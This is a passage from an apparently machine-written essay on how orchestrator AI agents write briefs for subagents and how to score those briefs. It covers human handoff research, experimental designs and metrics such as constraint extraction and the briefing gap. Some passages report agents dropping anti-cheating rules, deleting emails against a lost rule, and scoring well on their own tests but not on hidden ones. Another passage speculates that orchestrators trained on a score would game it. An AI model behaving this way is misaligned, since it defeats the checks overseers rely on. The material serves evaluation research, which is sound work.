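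HiddenBench shows that groups of models can fail in a similar setting. But a brief has only one writer, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly. The nearest equivalent would be a fact that appears several times in the orchestrator's context, which gives it more chances of being passed on. In the AppSci-Bench results, orchestrators hardly ever lost the field name on the task whose description repeated the instruction about it. This is consistent with repetition helping, though that task also differs from the others in other ways. The group effect seems more likely to matter at the end of a job, when an orchestrator reads the same finding in four reports and a crucial exception in one.

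### Questions, read-back and intent

Human handoffs work as well as they do partly because the receiver has more to go on than the message. Patterson and colleagues reanalysed 422 hours of observations at space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear power plants, a US railway dispatch centre and Toronto's ambulance dispatch centre. They looked for 21 handoff strategies and found 19 of them in at least one place. They did not measure whether any of these strategies prevented errors. They also drew part of the list from earlier work at mission control, which may be why so many turned up there.

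In all four workplaces, the two people talked face to face and the person taking over asked questions. Sixteen handoffs at mission control included 75 questions, or nearly five each. Most were requests for details or confirmation, but eight were challenges to what the outgoing controller had said, such as "Do you know that for sure?" A subagent that can't ask such a question has to accept a guess in its brief as fact.

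The newcomers also knew a lot already. They had the same training as the people they were replacing, and they read the logs and looked over the control panels before or soon after the conversation. At mission control the shifts overlapped by an hour, so the outgoing controller could watch and correct the replacement.

Questions can repair a message that would be hopeless as a brief. In one of the human building games that VanderHoeven and colleagues describe, a director says only "The long." The builder asks about the colour, a different director answers that the bottom block is green, and the builder makes a move.

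Read-back, in which the receiver repeats the information so that the sender can correct it, is the best-known safeguard, but people seldom use it unprompted. Patterson and colleagues never saw it in a handoff. In Geneva, all 30 doctors asked questions about the handoff they received, but only one summarised anything back, for a single patient. Read-back became more common at all nine I-PASS hospitals once the programme required it. In an anecdote from *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, a Mr Bassok spelled his name for a travel agent, who heard the last two letters as "OK" and sent a ticket for Y. Bass. Reading the name back would have exposed the error.

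Armies deal with the missing reply by normally including the commander's intent in an order. This is a short statement of what the operation is for and what situation it should bring about, so that subordinates can still act sensibly when the plan no longer fits the facts. The mission controllers did something similar when they passed on their team's position on possible changes of plan. For example, one team thought the crew should turn off a leaking power unit during re-entry, although the decision so far was to leave it on. A controller who knew this could argue for turning it off if somebody reopened the question during the next shift.

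A coder who reads only "use the provider's test account" might still test a refund on a colleague's real card through some other route. If the brief adds that no test may move real money, it rules this out even though the orchestrator never thought of it. By contrast, telling the reviewer that Hartwell wants refunds by Friday explains the hurry but not the purpose of the review.

An ordinary brief has few of these aids, since the subagent usually can't ask questions and nobody reads the instructions back. But a brief has some advantages over a handoff from a tired, busy doctor. It can be as long as necessary, its writer isn't interrupted, and the subagent can often look things up in the files.

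Omission rates alone don't allow a fair comparison between people and models. People may leave something out because they expect the recipient to ask about it, while a model's brief may have to supply what a colleague would already know from training. Incomplete handoffs can also help people, because a newcomer sometimes spots an error that the outgoing team has stopped noticing. An orchestrator that passes on all its conclusions may lose this benefit.

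### People in AppSci-Bench

AppSci-Bench has a human baseline, but it measures a different skill. Srivastava and colleagues had two people attempt each of the seven tasks, with a soft limit of four hours. Like the models, they had to find out what a simulated customer wanted and build a working agent. They could use Claude Code with Opus 4.8 for the programming.

The people drew out an average of 83% of the customer's requirements, compared with 65% for Claude Opus 5, the best of the models. They had a median of 22 exchanges with the customer (range 5 to 37) and kept asking new questions while they built, whereas the models tended to ask first and then build. More exchanges didn't guarantee a better result. On the invoice task, both people learned 92% of the requirements, one in 26 exchanges and the other in five.

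The most common mistake participants described making was to proceed on an unverified assumption or partial information. A subagent with an incomplete brief has to do the same because, unlike the participants, it cannot ask for what is missing.

All of this happens before anyone writes a brief. The AppSci-Bench audit classifies a requirement that nobody asked about as an elicitation gap, and a person who asks good questions may still write poor instructions. The extra information also did not lead to clearly better products. The people's average score was higher than Opus 4.8's on four of the seven tasks, one of them by only 0.01, and lower on the other three.

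Anyone in the baseline who used Claude Code presumably had to tell it what to build, in instructions much like a brief to a model. Srivastava and colleagues did not score those instructions. If the logs still exist, someone could check them for the same missing field names, although the participants could also run a test that showed whether their program was connected correctly.

In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers gave Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 the full requirements in writing and removed the customer. Scores rose by 7 to 20 points in all four comparisons. The experiment had only three builds per task and no significance test, but a complete document seems to have helped these models more than being able to ask the customer questions.

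### An experiment with the same recipient

None of the studies described here has people and models brief the same recipient on the same task. Such an experiment would need the following:

1. **Source material.** Each writer, human or model, gets the same conversation and files, and the same description of what the recipient can already see. Several independent people agree on the need set beforehand.
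2. **Recipient.** The same subagent, with the same tools, works from every brief, several times each. A second recipient from another developer would show whether models have an advantage when they write for their own kind. A group of human recipients would show the same for people.
3. **Questions.** Half of the recipients can put up to five questions to whoever wrote the brief. The others get no reply.
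4. **Scoring.** People who don't know who wrote a brief mark omissions, softened constraints and leakage item by item. They also guess whether the writer was a person, because a recognisable style could bias them. Automatic tests score the finished work.

The third condition matters most for the comparison. Let S be the recipient's success rate, with m for a model's brief, h for a human's, q for questions allowed and 0 for none. The extra benefit that questions bring to models' briefs is

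(S_mq − S_m0) − (S_hq − S_h0)

Suppose recipients who can't ask questions succeed 60% of the time with models' briefs and 70% with people's, and that allowing questions raises these rates to 80% and 82%. People's lead shrinks from ten points to two, and the formula gives 20 − 12 = 8 points. Recipients would then have known to ask for most of what the models' briefs lacked. If the lead stayed at ten points, the missing items would be the more dangerous kind that a recipient doesn't notice are missing, such as the rule about the live account.

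It takes about 350 independent runs per group to detect a difference between 60% and 70% by the usual statistical standards. Ten runs of one brief are not independent, so the experiment would need many tasks and many writers.

The length of the source material could determine the result. A person can read the 11,400 characters of an average PerspectiveGap task in about ten minutes, but reading the full history of a long agent run might take days. Models could do better on the long histories only because people skim them, so the experiment should include both lengths and record how long each person spent.

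*TeamBench* would allow a version of this comparison that is easier to run, because its executor already depends on the planner for constraints it can't read. Researchers could replace the planner with a person, leave the executor as it is, and score the work with the existing automatic tests.

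## Scoring a brief without an answer key

An evaluator who wants to score briefs from everyday work seldom has a list of what each one should contain. Any of three things may be missing:

- the right final answer, or some other test of whether the work succeeded
- the need set
- the orchestrator's context, meaning everything it had read when it wrote the brief

An evaluator may have a way to check the result, a list of what the subagent needed to know, or the orchestrator's context, without having the other two. A bug fix may come with a full set of tests even though nobody has worked out what the subagent needed to know. A market report has no single right answer, but an expert could still list the constraints on it. The context is usually available because agent systems tend to record what the model read and wrote, but privacy rules can prevent an evaluator from seeing those records.

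An evaluator who has the orchestrator's context can score a brief's fidelity, meaning whether each statement agrees with what the orchestrator had read and whether each constraint is as strict as it was originally. "Avoid changing the database tables where you can" fails this test, and so does the brief that turned a novel into a song. The evaluator can judge both without the final answer or the need set. The context also shows whether the orchestrator ever had an item that is missing from the brief, which is how Srivastava and colleagues identified hand-off losses in AppSci-Bench.

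### Why the context can't settle relevance

A brief can be faithful and still leave out something important. Whether an omitted item was relevant is a harder question, and the context and the brief can't answer it on their own. The argument has five steps:

1. An item belongs in the need set only if the subagent is more likely to go wrong without it.
2. That depends on what the subagent would do without the item. It might look the item up, guess it, or never reach the point where it matters.
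3. The context and the brief both exist before the subagent starts, so neither records what it would do.
4. Two subagents can therefore have different need sets although the context and the brief are the same.
5. A scorer that uses only the context and the brief has to treat the two cases alike, so it is wrong about one of them.

Suppose two coders get a brief without item 5, the warning that the payment provider's cancel function always returns the whole payment. One coder reads the provider's documentation before using any function and discovers this. The other doesn't read it first, so only that coder needed the warning.

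*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan et al., 2026) makes a similar argument about the summaries that replace an agent's older history. Metrics that compare a summary with its source treat all facts as equally important. To be sure of keeping the facts the agent will need, a summariser would have to keep nearly everything, which defeats the purpose of summarising.

One can object to the first step when the item is a constraint. An owner who forbids changes to the database tables probably wants every coder to know, even a careful one that wouldn't have changed them anyway. On this view, a brief should include a constraint whenever its scope covers the subagent's task, and the wording often makes the scope clear. A scorer can therefore judge omitted constraints from the context much better than omitted facts. A scorer could also avoid the third step by predicting what the subagent would do, but the score's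 accuracy would then depend on the prediction's.

### Extracting constraints from the transcript

One approach is to have a model read the orchestrator's context and list every constraint the user set. A second model then checks whether the brief states each one. Unlike scoring a summary, scoring a brief also requires deciding which constraints apply to which subagent.

Salle and colleagues used the first two steps and found that summaries of real coding sessions lost 19% of the constraints. With a judge from a different model family, the figure was 24.5%, or about 66 constraints instead of 51. A difference of a few points between two orchestrators therefore means little if different judges scored them, and perhaps not much even if the same judge scored both.

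The method needs only a few model calls per brief and doesn't require running a subagent. The extracted list serves as its implicit ground truth, so a brief can't lose marks for omitting a constraint that the extractor overlooked.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested how complete such lists can be, using AI systems that write a doctor's notes from the transcript of a consultation. People had listed the facts in 30 invented consultations, and a model extracted facts from the transcripts without seeing those lists. In the 27 extractions that passed a check by other models, it recovered 646 of the 650 listed facts. Extraction from an agent's history is likely to be less complete, because the history is much longer than a consultation and users often imply constraints instead of stating them.

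In the same study, a simple checker that extracted about 62 facts per consultation flagged 98.7% of the good notes as incomplete, because no sensible note includes everything that came up. A scorer that required a brief to contain every fact in the orchestrator's history would fail nearly all good briefs for the same reason.

Ranking the facts by importance would help, but models disagree about importance. When two models graded the same details without guidance, their agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). With a written rubric, two models reached 0.66, but the models and the details also differed, so the rubric may not explain all of the difference. Two graders who follow the same rubric can also agree and both be wrong about what a particular subagent needs.

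### Planting known constraints

An evaluator can insert constraints into a history instead of looking for existing ones. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 constraints and inserted them one at a time into 150 long histories, 50 each of chat, tool use and web research. A model then summarised each history, and a judge checked whether the summary still contained the constraint.

They also tested behaviour. A model that had the summary answered a question with two options, only one of which obeyed the constraint. A model may choose the right option by luck or habit, so the researchers measured how often it did so with the original history and no constraint at all. They also measured how often it did so when the constraint came directly after the summary, which gives an upper limit. If c is the rate of choosing the permitted option, then

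effective retention = (c_summary − c_none) / (c_restated − c_none)

Suppose the model chooses the permitted option 60% of the time without the constraint, 95% with the constraint restated, and 67% with the summary. Restating the constraint adds 35 points and the summary adds 7, so effective retention is 7/35, or 20%, even though 67% alone would have looked like a decent result.

Their inbox experiment shows how much a score based only on behaviour can miss. The summary lost the rule against deleting emails without permission in 75 of 100 sessions. The agent broke the rule in 28 of those sessions, and in two of the 25 where the summary kept it. An evaluator who looked only for unauthorised deletions would have missed 47 of the 75 losses.

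Summarisers may handle planted constraints differently from natural ones. Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints from real reports of software problems. No summariser kept more than 28.6% of these, but most did better than they had with planted ones, partly because the agents sometimes repeated the real constraints while working. A planted constraint is often unrelated to the conversation around it, so a summariser may reasonably treat it as less important.

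Nobody seems to have used this method on briefs, but it would be easy to adapt. An evaluator could plant one constraint that applies only to the coder, one that applies only to the reviewer, and one that the user later withdraws. The evaluator would know which brief, if any, should contain each constraint, and could count omissions, leaks and outdated rules. This provides a small answer key, but only for the planted constraints. The orchestrator also has to run again with those constraints in its context, so the method can't score a brief that already exists.

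### Asking the subagent what it understood

In a restatement test, a copy of the subagent explains what it has to do, what it must not do and what it should return before the work starts, like the read-back in a hospital handoff. The test should use a copy because thinking about the constraints might change how the real subagent behaves. It requires one short model call, plus the work of comparing the answer with the orchestrator's context.

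This test can expose ambiguity. If the subagent restates item 3 as "no single refund may exceed the payment", the brief didn't make clear that the limit applies to the total. But a subagent can't restate a rule it never received. If the brief omits item 6, which bans tests on the live account, an accurate restatement will omit it too, so the evaluator still needs a list of what the brief should contain.

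Specific questions are better at finding omissions, and researchers have long used them to score summaries. *QAEval*, the metric proposed in *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (2020), generates questions from a human-written summary, which is in effect the answer key, and measures what share of them can be answered from another summary.

Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongSumEval*, remove the need for one. A model writes 6 to 12 questions about the source document and ranks them by importance. It then tries to answer them from the summary alone, and must reply "UNANSWERABLE" if the information isn't there. The score is

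coverage = questions the summary can answer / all questions

On long documents, ranking summaries by this score and by people's ratings of coverage gave a correlation of up to 0.74, where 1 means the same order. The model's choice of questions acts as a hidden ground truth. The correlation may not hold for briefs, because people rate how well a summary covers the whole document, and a good brief leaves most of the document out.

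The result of such a test depends heavily on its details. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared ways to check summaries for factual errors and found that how the questions are written and how the system decides whether a text answers them were especially important. In the refund example, "Which account may you use for tests?" is a fair question, but "You mustn't use the live account, must you?" gives the answer away.

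Well-chosen questions can also detect softening and leakage. A subagent with the softened brief should answer yes to "Is a test on the live account ever allowed?" A reviewer that can name the client who threatened to leave has received information it didn't need.

### Counting clarifying questions

If subagents can send questions back, each question can be counted as a sign of a gap in the brief. This may need no extra data collection, since the questions are already in the logs. But the method treats the subagent's judgment of what is missing as the ground truth, and evidence from October 2026 suggests that models rarely stop to ask.

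*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action such as deleting a file. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. For 48 of the scenarios, the models were also given the task to carry out, with tools and an option to ask the user. Every model asked less often when carrying out the task than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

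The two settings differ in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show what caused the drop. But a subagent's position is much closer to the second setting. *DelegationBench* also can't show which models are best at noticing missing information, because the human annotators chose "ask for a missing fact" as the right response in only eight scenarios.

Models ask questions for different reasons. Pochampally classified 227 questions, and 120 were simple requests for permission. In the other 107, the model offered an alternative, asked about timing, or combined a request for permission with a request for information. Only some of these questions would point to a gap in a brief. A request for permission can even be a sign of a good brief, if the brief included an instruction to get approval first.

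Models did much better when a written policy settled whether to act or ask. Three of them were given such policies, and their accuracy was 97.3% to 100%. When the policies were in ordinary language, their only errors were unnecessary questions. If subagents behave similarly, checking whether the brief states a constraint is more informative than waiting for the subagent to ask about it.

### Model judges with rubrics

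A model judge reads the brief, usually with some of the orchestrator's context, and scores it. One call may be enough, which makes this the easiest method to run on thousands of briefs. The judge may miss information the brief leaves out, even if it catches errors in the text.

Fox and colleagues tested eight designs for a judge, all using the same GPT model, on 500 pairs of medical notes. Each pair had a good note and a copy with one error, which was an omission in 298 pairs and added or altered content in the other 202. The judges ranked the copy below the good note 79 to 94% of the time when it had added or altered content, but 50 to 63% of the time when it had an omission, where chance is 50%.

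Voting and automatic prompt optimisation did not make the judges usable on single notes. Most wording changes didn't help either, but explicitly telling the judge to report omissions raised the share it caught from 13.1% to 25.6%, while the share of good notes it wrongly flagged stayed at 12.1%. Making the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more. Doing this in separate calls caught 24.6% of omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of good notes. Doing it in a single prompt, with more room to reason, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

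Suppose the first pair of rates held for briefs, and 200 of 1,000 briefs had an important omission. The judge would catch about 49 of them and raise about 22 false alarms. It would miss 151 bad briefs, so nobody should rely on it to approve a particular one. It could still estimate how common omissions are:

omission rate ≈ (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

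In this example, that is (0.071 − 0.027) / (0.246 − 0.027), which recovers the 20%. The formula works only if the evaluator knows the judge's error rates for this kind of text. Fox and colleagues found that the thresholds they had set on their benchmark didn't carry over to notes from commercial products, so an evaluator would have to measure the rates again on briefs with items deliberately removed. And if one orchestrator's omissions are subtler than another's, the judge will catch fewer of them and make that orchestrator look better than it is.

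A developer could probably build better judges now, because the eight designs ran without reasoning. A Gemini judge whose reasoning couldn't be turned off, using one of the same prompts, caught about 20% of omissions with at most 3.6% false alarms. It was still much better at spotting added or altered content than omissions.

A rubric can prevent some scoring errors. *CompactionRL* (2026), which trains agents to work from summaries, uses one that would also suit briefs. It scores a summary from 0 to 5 for faithfulness and for usefulness to the agent that continues the work. The judge has to cite evidence, assess the summary separately from the later work, and avoid rewarding length.

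The usefulness score requires the judge to decide whether the summary caused a later mistake, and models may be poor at such judgements. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked model judges to predict whether a team of agents would succeed without some of its members, then ran the smaller teams to check. On a set of Minecraft planning tasks, the predictions were wrong in 30 to 52% of cases. The judges mostly erred by predicting success for teams that failed, and GPT-5.4 was no better than GPT-5 mini. Removing one sentence from a brief is a smaller change than removing an agent, but a judge with the same bias would too often decide that an omission did no harm.

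Some judges get the ground truth. *Orchestra-o1* (2026) trains an orchestrator on scores from a judge whose prompt includes the correct answer and an expert's decision at the same step. *SwarmBench* instead tells its delegation judge to ignore whether the answer was correct. A judge that has seen the answer can recognise a subtask that won't help reach it, but may also judge a brief by information the orchestrator didn't have.

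### The briefing gap

The most direct test is to run two versions of the same job and measure the briefing gap:

briefing gap = success rate with the orchestrator's full context − success rate with the brief alone

The subagent, its tools, its standing instructions and its time limit must be the same whether it receives the full context or the brief. Suppose a subagent succeeds in 80 of 100 runs with the full context and 62 of 100 with the brief, a gap of 18 percentage points. If adding one omitted constraint to the brief raises the success rate to 74%, that constraint accounts for 12 of the 18 points. Other omissions, unclear wording or chance account for the remaining six.

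Even 100 runs leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% margin of error is about 12 points on the 18-point gap and about 13 on the 12-point recovery, so the constraint might have had no effect. Reliably detecting a 12-point difference would take about 230 runs of each version. That is practical for a subagent that finishes in a minute, but hardly for one that takes several hours.

The closest large experiment tested summaries rather than briefs. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in three runs out of three. For each task, they stopped a successful run partway, had each of 12 models summarise the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the same agent continue from each summary three times, for 7,200 runs in total. The agent could take only as many further steps as the original run had needed. It succeeded in 56.7% of these runs on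 average, and in 68.5% when Claude Opus 5 wrote the summary, the highest rate for any model.

The true gap may be smaller than 43 points, because an agent that solves a task three times in a row may still fail the fourth time, and a fresh attempt from the full history might also run out of steps. The comparison between summarisers is more reliable because they all faced the same tasks and limits.

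*CompAct-Bench* also includes a control for the coding tasks, in which the agent continued from the partly finished files with no history or summary. When it resumed a quarter of the way through, it succeeded 66.7% of the time without a summary and 64.0% with one. When it resumed three quarters of the way through, the rates were 71.9% and 86.1%. The early summaries added nothing measurable, presumably because the agent could get what it needed from the task and the files. A test of briefs should have a similar control. If the subagent in the invented example succeeds in 50 of 100 runs with only a one-line task, the brief provides (62 − 50) / (80 − 50), or 40%, of the benefit of the full context.

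The gap can also be negative, as in the small GAIA test by Ruan and colleagues. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes three hand-picked cases in which MiniMax-M2.5 got a research question wrong with its complete history but right when it summarised the history at well-chosen moments.

Calculating the briefing gap requires a measure of success, so it can't be used when there is no known right answer. An evaluator could instead check whether the subagent does the same thing with the brief as with the full context. But this treats the full-context run as correct, so a brief that helps the subagent avoid a mistake in that run would lose marks.

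*Slipstream* applies a version of this idea that needs less compute to summaries. While one model writes the summary, the agent continues from its full history for a few steps. A judge then checks whether the summary contains the plans and facts behind those steps. This raised accuracy by up to 8.8 points over ordinary summarising. Of the errors that the researchers observed, 97% in web searches first appeared in the agent's next step, and 88% in coding tasks appeared within three steps.

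An evaluator could likewise start a copy of the subagent with the full context and note which items it uses. This requires no final answer, and it provides evidence of the subagent's behaviour, which the context and the brief don't contain. A few steps may not be enough to score a brief, though, because the coder in the refund example wouldn't need item 6 until it was ready to test the finished feature.

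### Credit for single items

An evaluator can find out which omissions cause a gap by adding or removing items in the brief and rerunning the subagent. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* did this with the parts of a constraint in its repair experiments. Dividing credit among the items is harder when one is useful only in combination with another.

Suppose the brief in the invented example omits both the rule that tests must use the test account and the location of that account's password. The password doesn't help a coder that doesn't know it must use the test account.

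| What the evaluator adds to the brief | Successes in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62 |
| The rule | 74 |
| The password's location | 62 |
| Both | 80 |

Adding only the rule raises the score by 12 points, and adding only the password's location doesn't change it, for a total of 12. Removing the rule from the complete brief lowers the score by 18 points, and removing the location lowers it by 6, for a total of 24. Adding both items raises the score by 18 points, which matches neither total.

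The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, solves this by averaging an item's contribution over every order in which the items could be added. If n is the number of items, S is any set of the other items, and v(S) is the success rate with S in the brief, then item i gets

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

With two items there are only two orders. The rule adds 12 points if it comes first and 18 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 15. The location adds 0 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its value is 3. The values now add up to 18.

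Testing every combination of items takes twice as many runs for each item added. Ten items can form 1,024 briefs, which at 100 runs each means 102,400 runs. Removing one item at a time takes 11 versions and 1,100 runs. Lu, Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches for whole agents in a team. The rankings usually agreed fairly well, with average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82, and removing one agent at a time used between about a twelfth and a half of the tokens that testing every combination did. The rankings disagreed when agents duplicated each other's work. In a team with two identical assistants for customer records and email, removing either one changed nothing, so removing one agent at a time gave most agents almost no credit. For the same reason, removing one item at a time gives no credit to a prohibition that a brief states twice.

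Credit also depends on what the evaluator counts as success. In a medical team that Lu, Huang and colleagues studied, replacing the model behind the "specialist" agent slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the score for ethical reasoning. In the refund example, the ban on changing the database tables might earn no credit if success means only that refunds work, but a great deal if the coder must also follow the owner's rules.

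### Four hard cases

Each of these methods can give a misleading score. The table shows how they cope with four difficult situations.

| Method | The brief copies everything | The subagent guesses the missing item | The constraint never comes into play | Someone trains the orchestrator on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting constraints | Full marks | Finds the omission | Finds the omission | It may paste every constraint into every brief |
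| Planting constraints | Full marks, unless some belong to other agents | Finds the omission in the text | Finds the omission in the text | It may learn to recognise planted items |
| Restatement and questions | Full marks, unless some questions test for leaks | May miss the omission | Finds it if a question covers it | It may write only for the likely questions |
| Counting clarifying questions | Good score | Good score | Good score | It may tell subagents not to ask |
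| Model judge | Depends on the rubric | May miss the omission | May miss the omission | It may learn what the judge likes |
| Briefing gap | Zero | Near zero | Near zero | It may do the work itself and put the answer in the brief |
| Adding and removing items | Finds harmful surplus | Gives the item no credit | Gives the item no credit | The same as for the briefing gap |

A brief that copies the whole context has a briefing gap of zero by definition, even if the extra material makes the subagent fail half the time. *CompAct-Bench* prevents copying by fixing the length of the summary, but one subagent may need three lines and another three pages. A better safeguard is to compare the copied brief with shorter ones, or to check whether it contains items planted for another agent.

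An omission that the subagent guesses correctly is only a problem for some purposes. If a company always uses the same strong subagent, an omission that it reliably guesses does little harm. But if the score is supposed to describe the orchestrator, lucky guesses shouldn't count, because the next subagent may be weaker. An evaluator can repeat the test with a weaker subagent or plant items that nobody could guess, such as an account number. However, these arbitrary details aren't much like the prohibitions that matter most, which a sensible subagent will often half expect.

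Constraints that rarely affect a run are harder to score, and most prohibitions are of this kind. Salle and colleagues tested agents on rebuilding a program from scratch, with rules against copying the original or going online. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped all the anti-cheating rules from 80% of its summaries, yet its test scores stayed about the same however early it had to start summarising. The tests measured whether the program worked, not whether the agent had followed the rules. An evaluator can make such a constraint matter by tempting the agent to break it. For instance, the test account could return an error in some runs, so that using the live account becomes the easy way to finish.

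Training on a score is likely to make it a less reliable measure. In AppSci-Bench's self-testing setting, Claude Opus 4.8's programs gained an average of 16.9 points on the model's own tests but only 3.2 on the benchmark's hidden ones. An orchestrator could manipulate even the briefing gap, because it produces much of the context used for comparison. If it filled its history with confusing notes, the full-context runs would get worse and its own briefs would look better.

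*DelegationBench* shows how easily a crude rule can earn a good score, and suggests a way to detect one. Pochampally's three-line keyword rule agreed with the human annotators on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. But the benchmark also contains 48 pairs of scenarios that differ in one feature, such as whether the user can undo a deletion. The rule's decision changed in only nine pairs (19%), while the models responded to the difference in 46 to 71%.

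The same approach would work for briefs. An evaluator could give an orchestrator the histories of the two shops from the earlier example, which are identical except for the sentence about the live account. A good orchestrator includes the rule in the brief for the first shop and omits it for the second, which has no live account. An orchestrator that has learned to mention test accounts whenever the word "payment" appears will wrongly mention them in the second brief too.
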